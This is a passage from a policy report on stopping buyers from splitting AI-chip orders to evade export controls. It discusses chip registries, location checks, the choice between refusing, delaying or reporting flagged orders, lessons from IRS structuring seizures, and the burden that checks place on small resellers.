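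Encrypted matching keeps the most information inside each company, which should appeal to foreign sellers that can't send customer records abroad. But a match still reveals that a rival supplies the same customer, which may be a trade secret. Encrypted matching also requires competitors to cooperate directly, so they would need legal advice on what they could do with the matches. In Aurora, the version that kept all data inside the banks reduced false positives by 40%, compared with up to 80% for a central system, and could miss connections between launderers at different banks.

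### Chips that change hands again

All three designs can miss chips that a buyer gets secondhand. Suppose Plover sells its 200 chips to Marsh without moving them from Dock Road. If Plover reports the sale, Marsh's total rises to 1,310. If it doesn't, the record will still list Plover as the owner, and an inspector could visit Dock Road, find all 200 chips at the right address and see nothing wrong.

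Marsh could also avoid Sellers A, B and C and buy from small resellers. An exchange that included only the large sellers would record those resellers as the final buyers.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, models two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy relatively small volumes from resellers in third countries. In the other, front companies that operate as real cloud providers buy larger volumes directly from server builders or chip makers. The report's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

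These totals suggest that missing resales could be a serious gap, but they don't measure its size. CNAS chose its two routes based on reported cases and its own judgment, and buyers using the small-volume route had no quantity threshold to avoid. Small orders may simply have attracted less attention.

The agency design could handle resale best, because a law could require every later owner to report. An exchange could require its members to make their customers report, but that duty gets weaker with each sale. Encrypted matching would handle resale worst, because every small reseller would need compatible software and honest customer records.

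### Proposals for chip registries and customer checks

A chip registry would track each chip instead of each order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies give advanced chips unique IDs, and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a chip until it is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also recording each chip's declared use and having outside auditors visit large data centers.

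If chips are tracked by serial number rather than by order, two reports about the same chip won't be counted twice, and investigators can trace a chip that turns up somewhere unexpected to its last known owner. But a registry doesn't link owners to each other. It would correctly list Marsh's chips under four company names, and someone would still have to discover that the four companies are connected.

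CNAS proposes a less ambitious duty to notify BIS about exports, reexports and changes of ownership of controlled chips. It believes BIS could introduce this under its existing powers. CNAS also wants chip companies to investigate customers more thoroughly and make their distributors do the same.

Avellar recommends that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden ties. If Seller B did this, it might learn that Kestrel's owner also owns Linnet, but it still wouldn't know that Linnet had bought 260 chips from Seller C. Avellar notes that these checks work before an export but can't monitor the customer afterward. Avellar also suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors to take on some of its work, though no such system exists yet.

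#### Location checks

Location checks could cover part of the period after a sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server, and argues that this would work better with a central registry. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that researchers at Georgetown University's CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than this method.

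The benefit is smaller for split purchases. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so an error of one millisecond in the round trip can shift the estimate by up to 100 kilometers. That is accurate enough to raise doubts about a chip that should be in Brazil but responds from China, though not to show that Merlin's and Osprey's chips are in the same room.

Congress is considering location checks in the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026) reported on November 18 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that lawmakers were still negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would also accept periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Rehman objects that owners could predict inspections and move chips beforehand, and that the bill gives the government too long to act.

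The industry's objections are mainly about feasibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him they could meet the requirements but put nothing in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to a request for comment.

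Others worry about surveillance and trust. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that location data would stay with the companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But customers may still distrust the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that China summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied, and warns that such fears could help foreign competitors. A registry of orders has an advantage here because it requires no change to the chip.

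#### Fewer buyers

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. If only a few large data centers could buy chips, sellers would have far fewer firms to check for links, and four unknown companies that each wanted 250 chips would stand out. This would burden buyers with good reasons to own their hardware, such as a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site.

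Marsh's four firms could still rent chips separately in the cloud. Even if Marsh rented everything under one name, it could disguise what the chips were for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone can get around a registry of how data centers use their chips by dividing one computing job so that it looks like several.

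## Should a flagged order be refused or reported, and what do mistakes cost?

Once sellers' linked records show which orders may belong to one hidden buyer, someone has to decide what to do about each order. Pharmacies on NPLEx refuse the sale, while banks accept the cash and report it. Indiana and Tennessee have tried both approaches with cold medicine.

### What police lost when pharmacies began to block sales

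Before the two states joined NPLEx, their lead-generating systems allowed purchases over the legal limit and recorded them. Because exceeding the limit was an offense, police could identify these customers from the records and get warrants to search the homes of suspected meth lab operators. Once NPLEx blocked such sales, the records no longer showed anyone exceeding the limit. Officials in both states told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify and investigations took longer.

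These are only the officials' impressions. GAO gives no figures on arrests or labs found before and after the switch, and Tennessee had been blocking sales for only about a year when GAO published its report.

The loss may also be smaller than it sounds. NPLEx records blocked attempts as well as purchases, so police can still find someone who tried to buy too much, though they no longer have a completed offense to justify a warrant. Some officials told GAO that they looked for suspects through informants, tip lines and traffic stops rather than tracking, and used the purchase records later as evidence.

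Nor did the leads stop the labs: Tennessee's sharp rise in incidents came while the state was still letting the sales through.

### Refuse, delay or ship

A chip seller with a flagged order has three main choices.

| Choice | If the buyer is splitting a purchase | If the buyer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no chips here, but knows to try another way | Loses the order |
| Delay for checks | Gets no chips yet, and may guess why | Gets the chips late |
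| Ship and report | Gets the chips, while investigators get a lead | Gets the chips on time, but may face questions |

There is a good case for letting a flagged cold medicine sale through, because one more box makes little difference and following the buyer may lead police to a lab.

An order for 250 H200s is a quarter of a 1,000-chip cluster, and the chips may be useful for years. US agents can't seize them once they are in China, though a report that investigators read after the export may still lead to a prosecution.

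Refusing an order also has the drawback of warning the buyer, who may close the shell firm, destroy records and set up another company. But that takes longer than sending a second recruit to a pharmacy, and the new company still has to find a seller with chips to spare. The warning matters most if sellers don't share records, because the buyer can then take the same order to a competitor.

Refusing an order doesn't have to end the investigation. In the case of the two Thai companies, the seller delivered nothing, but prosecutors still charged three people with conspiracy.

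The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already advises exporters to delay suspicious orders. It tells them to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, and ask about them. If the answers explain the red flag, the exporter may ship. If not, it should drop the deal or give BIS the facts, for example in a license application, and wait. An exporter that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew about a violation, so a seller can't safely decide on its own to ship and report. Separate BIS advice suggests notifying the bureau's enforcement office.

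If a seller waits for BIS, investigators also have the chance to run a controlled version of ship and report, which the seller can't arrange by itself. At the New Jersey warehouse, investigators watched the relabeling before BIS detained the goods, so they got both the evidence and the chips.

BIS uses a ship-and-report system in its November 2026 exemption for buyers with US headquarters, where it considers the risk lower, but the exemption covers ordinary orders and isn't a way to handle suspicious ones.

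Rented computing power is different because the provider can cut off access at any time. If it reports a suspicious customer and keeps serving them for two weeks, the customer gets two weeks of computing rather than years. But the provider can't take back a model that the customer has finished training and copied by then.

#### How much delay is worth it?

The previous section's invented example produced 90 true flags and 198 false ones. If the seller delays all of these orders, it holds up 2.2 honest buyers for every buyer who is splitting a purchase. If splitters were a tenth as common, it would hold up about 22 honest buyers for each one.

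A two-week delay takes up about 1% of the four years that IFP estimates a chip stays useful for frontier training, which is worth roughly $100,000 on a $10 million order. Even if 22 honest buyers were delayed for each splitter, the delays would cost only about $2.2 million for each $10 million order they stopped. This seems worthwhile if the chips would otherwise have gone to a prohibited user, though some honest buyers have deadlines that make a two-week delay much more expensive.

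Refusal is harder to justify on a flag alone, since 22 honest buyers could lose their whole orders. A short delay is therefore the better default, followed by a report to BIS if the buyer's answers don't hold up. Sellers can avoid warning a suspect by asking every large buyer the same questions.

### When the government seized first and asked later

Authorities can do a lot of harm when they treat a suspicious pattern as proof, as they did in cash reporting. Until late 2014, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regularly seized bank accounts because their owners' transactions looked like structuring. It often used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to a crime without convicting the owner.

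The Treasury inspector general for tax administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reviewed a random sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of those (91%) they found no sign that it came from crime. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the only alleged crime was structuring, and the government kept $17.1 million.

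Most of the owners ran businesses that handled a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. A judge usually had to approve the seizure but rarely heard the owner's side. The auditors examined warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations, and only six drew on an interview with the owner. Of the 229 interviews they reviewed, 210 took place after the seizure.

The patterns weren't always clear. In 29% of the 235 investigations, the documents also listed cash transactions above $10,000, which suggests the customer wasn't always trying to avoid a report.

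In 54 interviews, the owners gave reasonable explanations, such as restrictions in an insurance policy or a need for cash to buy inventory. In 43 of these cases, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Other owners said they worried about carrying more cash, or that someone at the bank had advised them to keep transactions small.

Many owners probably had broken the law, though. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. The audit is therefore better evidence that the penalties were disproportionate than that most owners hadn't structured their transactions. The admissions should also be treated with some caution, because agents explained rights such as the right to remain silent in only five interviews, and in 170 they mentioned the seizure only at the end or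 not at all.

Police also had a financial interest in forfeiture. State and local agencies that took part in an investigation could request a share of the proceeds, and received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. TIGTA doesn't show that this influenced which cases the agencies chose, but the risk is a good reason not to pay chip-order reviewers by the number of orders they stop.

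### Reform and refunds

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal year 2014, and it fell to 22 the next year.

The Justice Department followed in March 2015. In *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), Cronan, then acting head of the department's criminal division, explains that prosecutors now generally have to file criminal charges before seizing the money, or show probable cause to link it to other unlawful activity. If they find they don't have enough admissible evidence to win at trial, they must direct the agency to return the money within seven days.

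The IRS also sent more than 1,800 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back. It could decide requests about forfeitures it had handled internally, but the Justice Department decided those about forfeitures that had gone through a court. The table's figures come from the House Ways and Means Committee's *Hearing on Internal Revenue Service and U.S. Department of Justice Efforts* (2018).

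| | IRS decided | Justice Department decided |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions | 208 | 256 |
| Petitions the IRS favored granting | 174 | 194 |
| Petitions granted | 174 | 41 |
| Money returned | $9.9 million | $1.9 million |

The IRS and the Justice Department used the same regulations. Don Fort, who ran IRS criminal investigations, testified that his division gave extra weight to whether a violation was minor or part of a larger crime. Cronan said that the Justice Department weighed all the circumstances and had recommendations from local prosecutors as well as the IRS. The department's reasons for denial included convictions, other crimes and continued structuring after the forfeiture.

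The Justice Department may have had good evidence in many of these cases. But when one agency wants to grant 76% of the same petitions and another grants 16%, the outcome depends too much on who decides. A chip buyer who appeals a refusal would face the same problem unless the rule specified which facts matter most.

Congress wrote part of the reform into law in 2019. Under *Title 31* of the U.S. Code, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The restriction applies only to IRS seizures, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

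### Lawful reasons for divided chip orders

Chip buyers can also have ordinary reasons for placing several smaller orders.

| Reason | What sellers see | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A data center opens in four stages | 250 chips every few months | Construction schedule and power contract |
| No seller has 1,000 chips available | 250 chips from each of four sellers | Written offers for smaller quantities |
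| Two subsidiaries run separate businesses | 200 chips for each, with one parent | Separate sites, staff and customers |
| A university gets a grant in yearly installments | One order each year | The grant agreement |

A buyer can have a lawful reason for splitting its purchases and still exceed the threshold. The data center that opens in stages will have 1,000 chips, so a rule with a threshold of 300 should count them all. The construction schedule shows only that the buyer wasn't trying to evade the rule.

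During a shortage, the total can overstate how many chips a buyer intends to keep. A buyer who needs 250 chips may order 250 from each of two sellers and plan to cancel whichever order is slower. The sellers' shared records would show 500 chips until the buyer cancels one order. A seller should ask whether the buyer plans to cancel an order before treating the buyer as over the threshold.

### Requiring proof of intent before punishment

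A rule could require a license whenever linked orders reach the threshold, but punish buyers only if the government proves they meant to evade the requirement. The data center would have to apply for a license for its remaining chips, but would face no penalty for ordering in stages.

The rule would also need to specify what a buyer must know to be guilty of breaking it. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove a bank customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress then removed that requirement. The Court's stricter test might be more workable for chips, since a company that spends millions on them is more likely than a shopkeeper to have legal advice.

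But an intent test doesn't help much if the damage happens before anyone applies it. Structuring law already required intent when the IRS was seizing accounts. Only one owner in TIGTA's 252 legal-source cases pursued the dispute until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had filed too late. An honest chip buyer could likewise win an appeal but lose the project while waiting for the decision.

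The intent test therefore needs a limit on delays. As an illustration, a seller could have 14 days to question the buyer before it had to ship or refer the order to BIS, which would then have 30 days to decide. A deadline that is too short would let buyers through whenever BIS had too few staff.

Some buyers who split their orders would escape punishment by telling a plausible story, but they would still need a license to get the chips once their orders were added up.

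### Letting buyers declare linked firms

A buyer could also list its linked firms and planned purchases before the first order. The data center could get one license for all 1,000 chips and then order them as each stage opened, without a new check every time.

Marsh, the hidden buyer in the previous section, would leave the firms with nominee owners off the declaration. But signing it would still make Marsh easier to prosecute. A shared payer between two firms could be a coincidence or an arrangement between friends, but Marsh would find it much harder to claim that the link was innocent after signing a list that omits one of them. BIS already prohibits misrepresenting or concealing material facts in license applications and export control documents.

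It is hard to give honest buyers a reason to declare their common ownership. Two subsidiaries that want 200 chips each would be under the threshold separately, but would need a license if they declared their common parent. A rule could give declared groups a faster review, or give each subsidiary its own allowance if it shows that it operates independently. Faster review is safer because it would still cover the combined total, whereas a buyer splitting its orders could rent separate offices to qualify for extra allowances.

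Honest declarations can also be wrong. An investment fund may not know what every company it partly owns has ordered. The rule should therefore let buyers correct an omission without penalty if they do so before anyone finds it. The lists should go to BIS or an independent exchange, because competing sellers could use them to infer a customer's plans.

### What checks cost a small reseller

Checks cost a small reseller more per chip because much of the work is the same regardless of order size. In the EarthMade case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Suppose a seller keeps 5% of the price, spends $2,000 in staff time checking each new customer, and pays $20,000 a year for ownership data.

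| | Small reseller | Large seller |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Servers per customer | 1 | 20 |
| Income per server before checks | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Staff time per server | $2,000 | $100 |
| Ownership data per server | $2,000 | $20 |
| Share of income spent on checks | 29% | 0.9% |

Apart from the server price, these figures are invented, but they show why applying the same requirements to all sellers could drive small resellers out of the market. Exempting small resellers would be worse for enforcement, because buyers who wanted to avoid checks could buy from them. Chip makers could instead pay for a shared checking service, as drug manufacturers pay for NPLEx.

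### Why a seller might prefer not to know

A seller that asks difficult questions may lose the order to a competitor that doesn't. The answers can also create a legal duty, since the data-center rule depends on the seller's "knowledge".

The law limits how far a seller can benefit from ignorance. The definition of knowledge quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts". BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the product will go. What an employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

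BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag or a specific rule applies. As of May 2026, BIS listed 29 red flags, and none covered several customers with the same payer or repeated orders just under a threshold. The list isn't meant to be complete, so a seller may still have to ask about such signs. Adding them to the list would make it harder for sellers to claim that the signs meant nothing, and would be a small burden on honest sellers if they already had the information.

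Heavier penalties for missing split purchases would give sellers a reason to look for them, but also a reason to refuse any unfamiliar customer. A new company with a real data center could then be unable to find a seller.

Another approach is to protect sellers that check properly. In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a safe harbor from some knowledge-based liability for exporters that followed set steps. The bureau hoped this would encourage more exporters to check. It seems not to have adopted the plan, since the proposal would have deleted a sentence saying that the red-flag guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations, and that sentence was still in place in May 2026.

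A safe harbor for split orders would make asking questions less risky for the seller. It would have to exclude sellers that completed the required steps but still had good reason to think the buyer was lying. Otherwise a seller could collect the right forms from four shell firms, notice that one person had filled them all in, and still be protected if it shipped the chips.
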